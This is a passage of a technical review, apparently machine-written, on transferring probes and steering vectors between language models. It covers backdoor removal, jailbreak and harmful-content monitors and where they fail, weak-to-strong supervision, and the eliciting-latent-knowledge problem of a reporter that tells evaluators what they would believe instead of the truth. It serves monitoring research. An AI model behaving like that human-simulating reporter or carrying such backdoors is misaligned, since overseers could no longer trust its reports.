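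When Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, the answer probabilities mostly changed with steering strength much as they did with the 8B model's own vectors. They tested the same seven behaviours as Huang and colleagues, also with two-option questions, but did not compare the vectors with random ones.

By the two transfer rules, this map should carry probes and not steering vectors. An output vector is a kind of probe because it assigns a score to an activation, so a map fitted to output vectors estimates the matrix for probes. That matrix matches the one for steering vectors only if the models' spaces differ by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that this is nearly true at the output. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens and found that these similarities correlated strongly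 across model sizes in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but weakly in the Gemma 2 family. The steering tests cover only GPT-2 and Llama 3.

It is less obvious why a map for the output should work in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues point out that every layer adds its update to the residual stream, so part of a vector added early remains at the end, where it raises the scores of tokens with similar output vectors. When they transferred the vector for preferring short-term rewards from the 8B to the 3B model, the tokens nearest to it included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". The method may therefore work better for behaviours that a model expresses through particular words than for those that depend on further computation in later layers.

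### Nonlinear maps and backdoors

Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder instead of an affine map. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer's affine maps gave mixed or negative results, which seems to conflict with the successes above. The derivation for concept texts doesn't resolve this conflict, because it covers only maps that exactly fit fewer texts than dimensions, and a map trained in another way may not fit its texts exactly.

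With a nonlinear map F, unlike with a matrix, the transferred version of a steering vector v is F(h + v) − F(h), which depends on the activation h. If F squares a number, adding 1 to an activation of 1 changes the result by 3, while adding 1 to an activation of 3 changes it by 7. Getting a single transferred vector therefore requires choosing the activations at which to compute it. A flexible map also does not avoid the circularity of fitting on the concept's own texts, because it can reproduce the target model's activations on those texts at least as well as a matrix can.

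One task was to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns during training and shows only when a trigger appears in its input. Oozeer and colleagues report that transferred vectors predictably changed the target models' outputs on this task, in experiments across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also made the task harder by training models to acquire useful knowledge together with a backdoor, so that a good intervention has to remove the backdoor and keep the knowledge. Autoencoders between a base model and its fine-tuned version also served as a switch between the two models' behaviours. These two models share most of their training, so this is easier than transfer between models of different sizes.

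### Shorter reasoning in models up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko's experiment covers the widest range of model sizes and has the best controls. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often stop to check a step, using words such as "Wait". Vitenko looked for a direction that makes a model continue without these checks.

The steering vector came from a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of models trained together. One turns an activation into a description in words, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Vitenko took a single correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 places where the model was about to express doubt. At each place, Vitenko replaced the part of the description that predicted the next words with a prediction that the derivation would continue. The steering vector is the resulting change in the rebuilt activation,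 scaled to length 1 and averaged over the 35 places. During generation, Vitenko scaled the vector to α times the length of the current activation and added it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

To transfer the vector, Vitenko fitted a ridge-regression map to each larger model, at a layer about 70% of the way through, and used the map's matrix without its offset. The table gives the results on 400 questions from the MATH collection and 128 harder mathematics competition problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

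| Model | α | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competitions | Accuracy change, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The two largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, with only 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters active for each token. This design alone therefore cannot explain why mathematics probes transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, unless it affects probes and steering vectors differently.

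The reductions in output length on MATH are similar at every model size partly because Vitenko chose the steering strength for each larger model to match the 1.7B model's reduction on development questions as closely as possible, provided that accuracy hardly fell. An arbitrary direction would not have produced these reductions at any strength. Random vectors from the 1.7B model, sent through the same maps, made the output 6.6% longer in the 8B model, 7.2% longer in the 30B and 3.5% longer in the 235B.

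Among the experiments with learned maps, this one most clearly shows an effect that random vectors do not have. The anchor-based vectors of Kim and Han also had larger effects than random vectors of equal strength. The language vectors of Chen and colleagues hardly need this comparison, because a random vector is unlikely to make a model answer in German. It remains unclear how much a random vector of the same strength would have changed the answers to the attitude questions used by Huang, Bello and Lee and their colleagues.

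The mapped vector saved more tokens than a mean difference computed in the larger models themselves, which saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B. The two vectors come from different methods, so this does not show that transfer improved anything. Using the mean difference in both models gives a fairer measure of the loss in transfer. The mean difference from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% after transfer to the 8B, about four-fifths of what the 8B model's own vector saved.

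On competition problems, the vector saved less and reduced accuracy more. On a standard set of 500 MATH problems, steering the 1.7B model did not lower its accuracy at the easiest of five levels, but lowered it by 8.2 points at the hardest. Harder problems probably need more of the checks that the vector suppresses. A probe on the 1.7B model's activations predicted whether a useful check was about to begin with an AUROC of 0.84, but switching the steering off at those moments preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random ones. The vector therefore transfers a general tendency to check less, without separating useful checks from useless ones in any of the models.

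Vitenko also tried to read the larger models by mapping their activations down to the small model's width and applying its description tool, which translates activations into words and back. On web and chat text, the rebuilt activations captured 33% of the variance in the 8B model and 39% in the 30B, compared with 63% in the 1.7B. The maps alone would have kept 58% and 69%, so the translation lost a further 25 and 30 percentage points.

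A harder test used places where the small and large models, given the same text, differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. The descriptions of the two models' activations hardly reflected this difference, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. They mostly described the shared text and captured very little that was specific to the larger model.

### Parts of a steering vector that belong to one model

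Two models' vectors for the same trait can differ in their effects as well as their coordinates. Research on *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data, provides evidence for this. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists also tends to name cats as its favourite animal. This works mainly when teacher and student start as the same model.

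In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a steering vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, and training on the number lists shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. When teachers were steered with random vectors that corresponded to no recognizable trait, their students learned those vectors too.

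Blank and colleagues explain this by dividing a vector's effects into those that follow from its meaning, such as talking about cats, and those specific to the model, such as small shifts in which numbers it produces. The number lists carry only the model-specific effects, but a student that starts as the same model can reproduce them by learning the whole vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the same shifts in numbers don't correspond to such a vector.

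To test this, they computed vectors for ten animal preferences and emotions in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They steered each model with its own vector and measured whether it became better at predicting text that either model had written under the influence of the trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and made no difference for Qwen's ordinary text about the trait. Between two versions of OLMo-3, steering helped in every combination.

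Blank and colleagues' result suggests a limit on what alignment can achieve, though it does not show that an aligned vector would fail, because they did not map any vector from one model to the other. A map that turned Qwen's cat vector into OLMo's would have to replace the effects peculiar to Qwen's vector with those peculiar to OLMo's, and the general text used to fit a map provides little information about either. A transferred vector may therefore produce the intended behaviour along with side effects that neither model's own vector has. Testing only the intended behaviour would miss these, which is a reason to compare vectors at equal levels of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

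## Knowing which concepts a set of carried probes covers

A transferred probe gives every text a score, whether or not the transfer worked. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, probes moved from the 70M Pythia model to the 160M one worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language. Retraining the poor ones on the larger model restored their performance, so the larger model contained the information. Someone without labels for that model would not have noticed these failures.

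Lee and Kondor propose a way to warn, without target labels, when a new probe may be unreliable. A set of probes, which they call a *bank*, depends on only a few directions in the source model's activation space, and these directions span a subspace. They align only that subspace with the target model and trust a new probe to the extent that it lies in the subspace.

### The probe-visible quotient

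The *probe-visible quotient* is the activation space with two activations counted as the same point whenever each probe in the bank gives them the same score. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the bank contains the probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3) both score 2 on the first probe and 3 on the second. Neither probe uses the third coordinate, so both activations become the point (2, 1) in the quotient.

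In symbols, let W be the matrix with one probe in each row, and H the space of activations. The invisible directions are

K = {v : Wv = 0},

and the quotient is H/K, in which two activations count as equal if their difference lies in K. Lee and Kondor prove that the quotients of two models match exactly if their probes produce the same family of scores, provided that different probes in a model always give different scores. This requires less than their theorem on models with identical outputs, because the rest of the activations can differ in any way.

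To compute coordinates for the quotient, they take the singular value decomposition of W and drop directions whose singular values are below a thousandth of the largest. The remaining directions form the rows of a matrix Q, which are perpendicular and have length 1. In the example, Q can have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Ridge regression on unlabelled texts then gives a matrix T that predicts the source's quotient coordinates from the target's activations:

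T h_T ≈ Q h_S.

The *in-span fraction* measures how much of a new probe w lies within the covered directions:

in-span fraction = |Qw|² / |w|².

The in-span fraction is 1 for any probe in the bank and 0 for a probe perpendicular to all of them. In the example, the probe (0, 3, 4) has a covered part of (0, 3, 0), so its fraction is 9/25, or 0.36.

This method is closely related to the ordinary learned map. Let N be the full map from target to source activations, fitted on the same texts with the same penalty. Ridge regression fits each output separately, so T = QN. Transferring w through the quotient therefore gives the target probe

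Tᵀ(Qw) = Nᵀ(QᵀQw).

The product QᵀQw is the covered part of w, so the method deletes the uncovered part of the probe and transfers the rest with the full map. A probe in the bank has no uncovered part, so the result is still Nᵀw. Lee and Kondor's results agree with this derivation, since the two methods performed identically for concepts in the bank, whatever the amount of alignment data.

### Covered and uncovered concepts in synthetic data

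Lee and Kondor first tested the method on artificial activations. Eight hidden numbers determined the concepts, and both models encoded all eight. The source had 64 dimensions and the target had 128, and each also had up to 56 dimensions of unrelated variation. The bank contained five probes, and they fitted the map on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5.

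| Method | Covered concepts, no unrelated variation | Covered concepts, 56 dimensions | Uncovered concept, no unrelated variation | Uncovered concept, 56 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.484 | 0.519 |
| Full map | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Eight directions of largest variance | 0.996 | 0.573 | 0.996 | 0.585 |

The last row is a reason not to reduce activations to their main directions before fitting a map, since those directions may be unrelated to the concept.

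The target model encoded the uncovered concept, and the full map transferred it correctly. The quotient method scored at chance on that concept because it had deleted the entire probe, yet Lee and Kondor count this rejection as an advantage.

A second experiment rotated a concept gradually from covered to uncovered. A concept at an angle θ from the covered directions has an in-span fraction of cos²θ. Accuracy was 0.83 at 30 degrees, 0.75 at 45 and 0.67 at 60. These values match 1 − θ/180, the fraction of normally distributed data on which two directions at that angle give scores of the same sign. They could have been predicted from the source model alone. A better test of a warning would include a concept that the target lacks.

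### Moving eleven probes between language models

For the test on real models, Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Five covered toxicity, jailbreaking (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), harmful content, sentiment and the categories of a moderation dataset. The other six covered specific kinds of harm from BeaverTails. The alignment used about 21,000 different texts from the training portions of the concept datasets. The table gives AUROC for the five main concepts, with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a control.

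| Concept | Source | Qwen 3B | Qwen 14B | Qwen Coder 7B | Mistral 7B | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

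Most probes lost little performance when transferred, including to the 14B model, the only target clearly larger than the source. Jailbreak detection on Mistral was the main failure.

The transferred probes also scored higher than probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model in three of four comparisons. For toxicity, the transferred probe scored 0.952 on Qwen 3B and 0.926 on Mistral, against 0.896 and 0.912 for the newly trained probes. For sentiment, the scores were 0.966 and 0.972, against 0.958 and 0.975. Adjusting the transferred probes with 25 target labels made all four worse.

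This comparison covers only the two concepts that transferred best, and the limit of 500 labels is artificial. The source's labels describe the text, not the model, so anyone who had them could have trained a new probe on all of them. This would have taken little extra compute, because fitting the alignment had already involved running those texts through the target.

A further experiment used the transferred probes to pick the reply with the lowest risk score from eight replies to each prompt. This reduced the share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen 3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 6.0% on Qwen 3B and from 0% to 5.0% on Mistral. The full map ranked the replies identically, as the derivation predicts for probes in the bank.

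### Failures that the in-span fraction cannot detect

The in-span fraction depends only on the source's probes, so it is the same for every target. It is about 1 for the eleven probes even when the target is the untrained model, where the probes are nearly useless. It is also about 1 for jailbreaking on Mistral.

Unsuitable alignment texts cause another failure of this kind. When Lee and Kondor aligned Qwen 3B using only movie reviews, the sentiment probe still scored 0.966, but toxicity fell to 0.596 and jailbreaking to 0.523. With only Toxic-chat conversations, toxicity scored 0.902, jailbreaking 0.941 and sentiment 0.871. The in-span fractions were the same in both cases. Changing the unlabelled text was enough to restore the toxicity and jailbreaking probes, which supports the earlier suggestion that maps lose concepts that are rare in the alignment texts.

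The jailbreaking probe gave an even stranger result: it transferred better when Lee and Kondor removed it from the bank and kept only the part that the other ten probes covered. Its in-span fraction was 0.17, so it was supposedly uncovered, yet that part had an AUROC of 0.922 on Mistral, compared with 0.669 for the whole probe, which counted as covered. Most of the deleted part apparently did not carry over to Mistral, while the part shared with toxicity and harmful content did.

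Lee and Kondor also report that replacing a 16-concept bank with the eleven-probe bank raised toxicity detection on Mistral from 0.764 to 0.924. They attribute the gain to fewer near-duplicate probes. But both banks contained a toxicity probe, and by the derivation above, the other probes in a bank cannot affect how the toxicity probe transfers. The two banks also used differently centred activations, which changes the probes and is a more likely cause of the gain.

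A controlled experiment supports this reading. Adding near-duplicates to a bank of five probes left the average AUROC on Qwen 3B at 0.897. Replacing three-quarters of the original probes with near-duplicates lowered it to 0.855, because the bank had lost some of its directions.

### Successes counted as silent failures

The case for the quotient depends on concepts outside the bank. Lee and Kondor argue that the full map can hide a lack of coverage for these concepts. They built a bank from eight concepts and transferred probes for three others.

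| Concept outside the bank | In-span fraction | Quotient, Qwen 3B | Quotient, Mistral | Full map, Qwen 3B | Full map, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.020 | 0.760 | 0.777 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| Harmful overall | 0.124 | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.768 |

The full map had a higher AUROC in every case, by more than 0.25 for privacy violations. These AUROCs were measured on the target with labelled test data, so they are evidence that the full map worked.

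Lee and Kondor nevertheless use the term *silent failure* for a concept whose in-span fraction is below 0.05 but whose full-map probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three targets. Every silent failure is therefore a successful transfer that the in-span fraction did not predict.

In a test with 21 concepts and a bank of eleven probes, a rule that rejects probes with an in-span fraction below 0.05 would have needlessly discarded probes for five of the 21 concepts (23.8%). All five must be among the ten concepts outside the bank, so the rule would have needlessly discarded half of those. With a bank of only five probes, the number rises to eight (38.1%), which is half of the sixteen concepts outside that bank. Judging the rule requires knowing how many of the probes it rejects would have failed. The rule also accepts the jailbreaking probe on Mistral, whose AUROC of 0.669 is below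 the 0.75 that Lee and Kondor require.

They accept the loss because a user without target labels cannot tell a working full-map probe from a broken one. They argue that an uncovered concept may transfer through incidental correlations rather than its own direction, and that a user should prefer a probe with some stated reason to work. They acknowledge that the in-span fraction, a geometric measure, can reject good probes.

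The problem is real, but the in-span fraction does not solve it, because it contains no information about the target. The argument about correlations also applies better to the quotient than to the full map, because the quotient has to rebuild an uncovered concept from the other probes, while the full map transfers the concept's whole direction.

For concepts that passed the 0.05 threshold, using the quotient instead of the full map lowered AUROC by 1–3 points with the eleven-probe bank and 4–7 points with the five-probe bank. A user could avoid this loss by using the in-span fraction only to decide whether to trust a probe, and then transferring the probe with the full map.

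Coverage would be more useful if someone had already checked the bank's probes on the target model. A new probe within the span is a weighted sum of the bank's probes, so its score is the same weighted sum of their scores, which are known to be reliable. Checking the bank requires target labels for its probes, but not for each new concept.

### How well the in-span fraction predicts performance

Across 18 concepts, the in-span fraction had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the target, with the AUROC of probes transferred through the quotient. Eleven were in the bank, with fractions of about 1, and seven were outside it. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the gap between these groups, since AUROC averaged about 0.89 for concepts in the bank and 0.71–0.74 for those outside it. Some gap is expected because the quotient deletes part of every probe outside the bank.

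The evidence is much weaker for the full map, which deletes nothing. The correlation between a probe's uncovered share and the AUROC it lost in transfer was 0.07 to 0.40, and the confidence intervals for all three targets included zero.

Another experiment removed each of 13 concepts from a bank in turn, which gave in-span fractions between 0.003 and 0.288. Within this narrow range, the published figures give a correlation of less than 0.1 between the fraction and AUROC on each of the three targets. For example, jailbreaking scored about 0.93 with a fraction of 0.161, while privacy violation scored about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, despite a higher fraction of 0.206.

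One reason for the poor prediction may be that the in-span fraction measures the length of a probe vector, while performance depends on the scores the probe gives. In the three-dimensional example, the probe (0, 3, 4) had a fraction of 0.36. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 and the third 0.1. The variance of the score is then 9 × 1 + 16 × 0.01 = 9.16, and the covered second coordinate accounts for 98% of it.

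Stretching the activation space also changes the in-span fraction, without changing what the model represents. This is awkward for a method based on the principle that probe results should not depend on the choice of coordinates. The fraction of variance in the new probe's scores that the bank's scores predict would not have this problem.

### Other warnings that need no target labels

A more direct check is to compare a probe's scores before and after transfer. A user can run new, unlabelled texts through both models and see whether the source probe and the transferred probe agree. A step in one of Lee and Kondor's proofs shows how such a comparison limits the number of different verdicts. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, either the source score was within some distance γ of it or the two scores differ by at least γ. Therefore

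share of different verdicts ≤ share of source scores within γ of the threshold + (mean squared difference) / γ².

For example, if 10% of source scores lie within 1 of the threshold and the mean squared difference is 0.05, the probes disagree on at most 15% of texts.

This check works for any probe, whether or not it belongs to a bank, and it should reveal when the target model is untrained. But the texts must include enough examples of the concept, or the probes may agree only because nothing triggers them. Agreement is also the wrong goal when the label describes the target's own behaviour. For example, a probe that predicts the source's mistakes could give exactly the same scores after transfer and still be wrong about a target that makes different mistakes.

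The map's overall error on new texts is less informative than the error for a particular probe. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well through maps that explained less than half of the variance on the relevant texts.

For anchored probes, a large distance between new texts and their nearest anchors may be a sign that the probe will perform worse. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, the average angle to the nearest anchor was 69.3 degrees and the AUROC within each model fell by 17.3 points. In the other direction, the angle was 67.7 degrees and the AUROC fell by 9.3 points. Across all their tests, the angle and the drop in AUROC were only moderately related, and they do not consider the angle an established predictor. The distance measures how well the anchors cover the new texts, so it may be small even when the two models represent the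 concept differently.

The target model's accuracy was a far better predictor of how well trivia probes transferred, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, but published benchmark results could be a rough substitute.

Calibrating among several source models also helps, but it can miss failures. The mathematics probes that Bakker and Louizos chose this way still failed on GPT-OSS-20B. A user could also transfer probes from several sources and check whether they rank the target's texts alike. If they don't, at least some of them are wrong, though even probes that agree could share the same mistake.

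Steering vectors need different warning signs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studies vectors used in the models they came from and sorts their failures into four types. The most common type, accounting for 30–90% of failures depending on the model family, occurs when a prompt's activation points against the steering direction. Another 10–27% occur where the model is highly sensitive to small changes in its activations. Measuring either condition requires only running the model, so both could also serve as checks on a transferred vector.

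Past probe failures can help predict new ones. Duan trained models to predict how much a frozen probe would degrade after an update, using the type of update, the layer and properties of the probe on the original model. In tests on types of update, monitoring tasks or models left out of the training data, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages over similar past cases. The advantage was smallest for a model left out of training, at 0.669 against 0.643, and that test had only two models. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them with the learned predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than the alternatives did. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to check first, not as a substitute for testing them on the updated model.

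## Whether weak-model labels reach what only the strong model represents

Someone who can check only a weak model's work may want a probe trained on that work to catch errors in a stronger model that the weak model would miss. Probes transferred with a learned map are poorly suited to this, because fitting the map amounts to training the strong model's probe on the weak probe's scores. An experiment with three Llama models is more promising, but its probe may detect only which answer the strong model is about to give.

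### A carried probe as a copy of the weak probe

By the probe rule, a probe w from the weak model becomes Nᵀw in the strong one, where N is the fitted map from strong activations to weak ones. The carried probe therefore estimates the weak model's activation and scores the estimate. If ridge regression supplies the map, and t and s stand for the strong and weak models' activations, then

Nᵀw = (C_tt + λI)⁻¹ C_ts w.

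The same expression also solves a simpler problem, in which ridge regression predicts the weak probe's score for every unlabelled text from the strong model's activations. Both procedures give exactly the same probe, so the human labels affect it only through the weak probe's scores. For maps fitted with extra terms, like those of Chen and colleagues, this holds only approximately.

A probe fitted to imperfect scores can outperform the probe that produced them. Suppose the strong model represents truth linearly, with t = 1 for true statements and t = −1 for false ones. The weak probe's score is 0.6t + 0.8e, where e is a normally distributed error with variance 1, unrelated to truth. This gives the weak probe an AUROC of 0.86. If nothing in the strong model's activations predicts e, the regression cannot reproduce it, so the carried probe's score is 0.6t, which separates true statements from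 false ones perfectly.

But if e measures how plausible a statement sounds to a layperson, and the strong model represents that too, the regression reproduces the error exactly and the AUROC stays at 0.86. A stronger model probably represents more of the causes of a weak model's mistakes, so the regression can reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. Under certain assumptions, a strong model trained on a weak model's outputs beats the weak model by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For a linear probe fitted without a penalty, the result is Pythagoras's theorem. If truth is a linear function of the strong model's activations, then

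error of the weak probe = error of the carried probe + disagreement between them,

where each term is a mean squared difference. When the strong model does not represent e, the numbers are 0.80 = 0.16 + 0.64. When it does, the disagreement is zero and the carried probe gains nothing.

This complicates the check described in the previous section, which compares a probe's scores before and after transfer. If the scores agree closely, the transfer worked, but the transferred probe has hardly improved on the weak one. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement if the strong model represents truth linearly but otherwise may just be damage from the map.

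### The width limit

The matrix N has one row for each dimension of the weak model. Every carried probe Nᵀw is a weighted sum of those rows, so all possible carried probes lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the weak model has. Chen and colleagues point out the same limit for transferred autoencoders. Gemma 2 2B has width 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has width 3,584, so carried probes cannot read at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger model. A concept that the 9B model represents only in those dimensions would have no effect on any carried probe.

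The limit is less severe than it appears from the number, because a concept direction usually lies partly inside and partly outside the reachable subspace. A randomly placed subspace would contain about 64% of the squared length of a typical direction, and the closest reachable probe would have a cosine of about 0.8 with that direction. But the real subspace consists of the directions that help predict the weak model's activations, so a concept that the weak model lacks is likely to fall mostly outside it. This can happen even if the two models have the same width.

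The width limit doesn't apply to anchored probes, because they apply a rule learned from the weak model's angles directly to the strong model's angles, without estimating the weak model's activation. Only the number of anchors limits them. The argument that a carried probe copies the weak probe's scores also doesn't apply to them.

### Strong models trained on weak labels

Since a carried probe is a linear function trained on a weak probe's scores, the experiments on weak-to-strong training are relevant to it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large models on labels from small ones and measured the *performance gap recovered*,

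PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the small supervisor's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's performance after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the same three quantities.

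When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the PGR was typically about half. Adding a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised the PGR to nearly 80%. This term lets the strong model keep a confident prediction that differs from the weak label, which ordinary regression onto a weak probe's scores does not do. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

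The gain also depends on how weak the supervisor is. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeated Burns and colleagues' vision experiment with supervisors of different quality. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the strong model's ceiling of 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* likewise attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that training too long makes the strong model fit the errors in the weak labels.

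Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about superhuman models. Their strong models may not have had features suited to imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will probably represent human judgement very well, as in the example where the strong model represents e. Their models had also seen human-level performance on similar tasks during pretraining, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit than knowledge no person has written down.

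### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Bakker and Louizos tested anchored probes on Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from all subjects of MMLU, and each had one correct and one incorrect option. The probe used activations just before the answer to predict which option was correct. They varied the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000 and used 300 or 1,000 anchors. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over these conditions and three random seeds.

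| Source of the probe | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 51.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| 70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 |

The probe from the 1B model scored only 68.2 on its own model, but on the 70B it nearly matched the native probe's 96.0. If we treat these two scores as the weak performance and the ceiling, the transferred probe recovered 96% of the gap. Bakker and Louizos suggest that researchers could develop probes on the 1B model and deploy them on the 70B with little loss in performance.

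The probe learned from the dataset's correct answers, though, not from weak labels. These included answers to questions that the 1B model would get wrong. The experiment shows that a probe trained on correct labels can find a useful rule in a weak model's activations. It does not test whether a probe could do the same with labels restricted to what the weak model gets right.

### The correct answer or the coming answer

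The 1B model's probe may have found a representation of the correct option that both models share. Or it may detect which option the model is about to choose, a possibility the trivia results also raised. In the 1B model, that choice would be only loosely related to the correct answer, so the probe would do poorly. The 70B model is usually right, so the same probe would do well there. Such a probe would be of little use as a monitor, because the model's answer would soon provide the same information.

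We can estimate how well a detector of the coming answer would score. Suppose a model's preference for one option over the other is normally distributed, with the same spread whichever option is correct. If the model answers a share a of the questions correctly, the AUROC of its preference is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(a)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to the average accuracy of the six models in Bakker and Louizos's main trivia experiment. The last two columns repeat measured results from that experiment.

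| Two-option dataset | Models' accuracy | Expected from the coming answer alone | Carried probe | Target's own anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 75.6 | 72.5 | 89.1 |
| MMLU (miscellaneous) | 87.4% | 94.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ | 95.8% | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

The transferred probes scored within about three points of what a detector of the answer a model is about to give would score. Only the target models' own probes on TruthfulQA clearly beat such a detector, which suggests that these models represent the correct answer to some questions they get wrong, in a form the transferred probes missed. The formula is a rough guide, since it treats six models as one and assumes normal distributions. Still, it implies that the 70B model would need to answer only about 87% of its questions correctly for such a detector to score 94.8.

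The link between a target model's accuracy and how well probes transfer to it is also consistent with the probes detecting the answer the model is about to give. On two-option TruthfulQA, the six targets rank in the same order by accuracy as by how well other models' probes worked on them. If a probe detected the truth independently of the model's answer, we would expect its performance to track the model's accuracy less closely. But more accurate models may also represent the truth more clearly, so the correlation doesn't show whether the probes detect the truth or the coming answer.

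Further evidence comes from a test in which Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt without refitting anything. The targets' own probes for the correct option lost 8.1 points on average, while the transferred and calibrated probes changed by only 1.1. Probes for the answer the model was about to give were also fairly stable. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a model's own probe uses features that are informative but tied to one model and one style of prompt.

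Some of the Llama results do not fit this explanation. If every probe detected only the coming answer, all three probes should score about the same on any one target. But on the 8B model, the probe from the 70B scored 76.0 and the probe from the 1B scored 86.5. On the 1B model, its own probe scored 68.2, but the other two were no better than guessing. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on larger models rely on finer distinctions that a small model lacks or encodes differently.

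Testing the probe only on questions that the 70B model gets wrong would distinguish the two explanations, and it would require no new labels. On those questions, a probe that detects the correct option would have an AUROC above 0.5, while a probe that detects the answer the model is about to give would have an AUROC close to 0. The largest condition had 2,000 test questions, so if the model got a tenth of them wrong, about 200 would be available for each seed.

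### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses a problem whose central difficulty is that the labels fit two different rules. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine while the diamond is gone. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The task is to train a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state, to answer truthfully.

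Training the reporter on simple situations where people are sure what happened could produce either of two reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe. Both would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera picture and the actions. Their answers differ only where people are wrong, so people cannot supply the labels that would distinguish them. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

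A probe carried from a weak model by regression resembles the human simulator, except that it predicts the weak probe's output on a text instead of a person's judgement. A native probe trained on easy labels may learn either to imitate the source of its labels or to read what the strong model represents, but the map pushes the carried probe towards imitation.

The translation may also need more than one direction. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor represents what is at every point in space. The human concept is then a function of many of the predictor's variables. A strong model could represent everything needed to answer a question without having a single direction for the answer, in which case no linear probe would find the answer.

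Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, and call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer that its evaluator would believe. The theorems concern agents that behave optimally, as measured by the training objective, under any change to the environment that the theorem considers:

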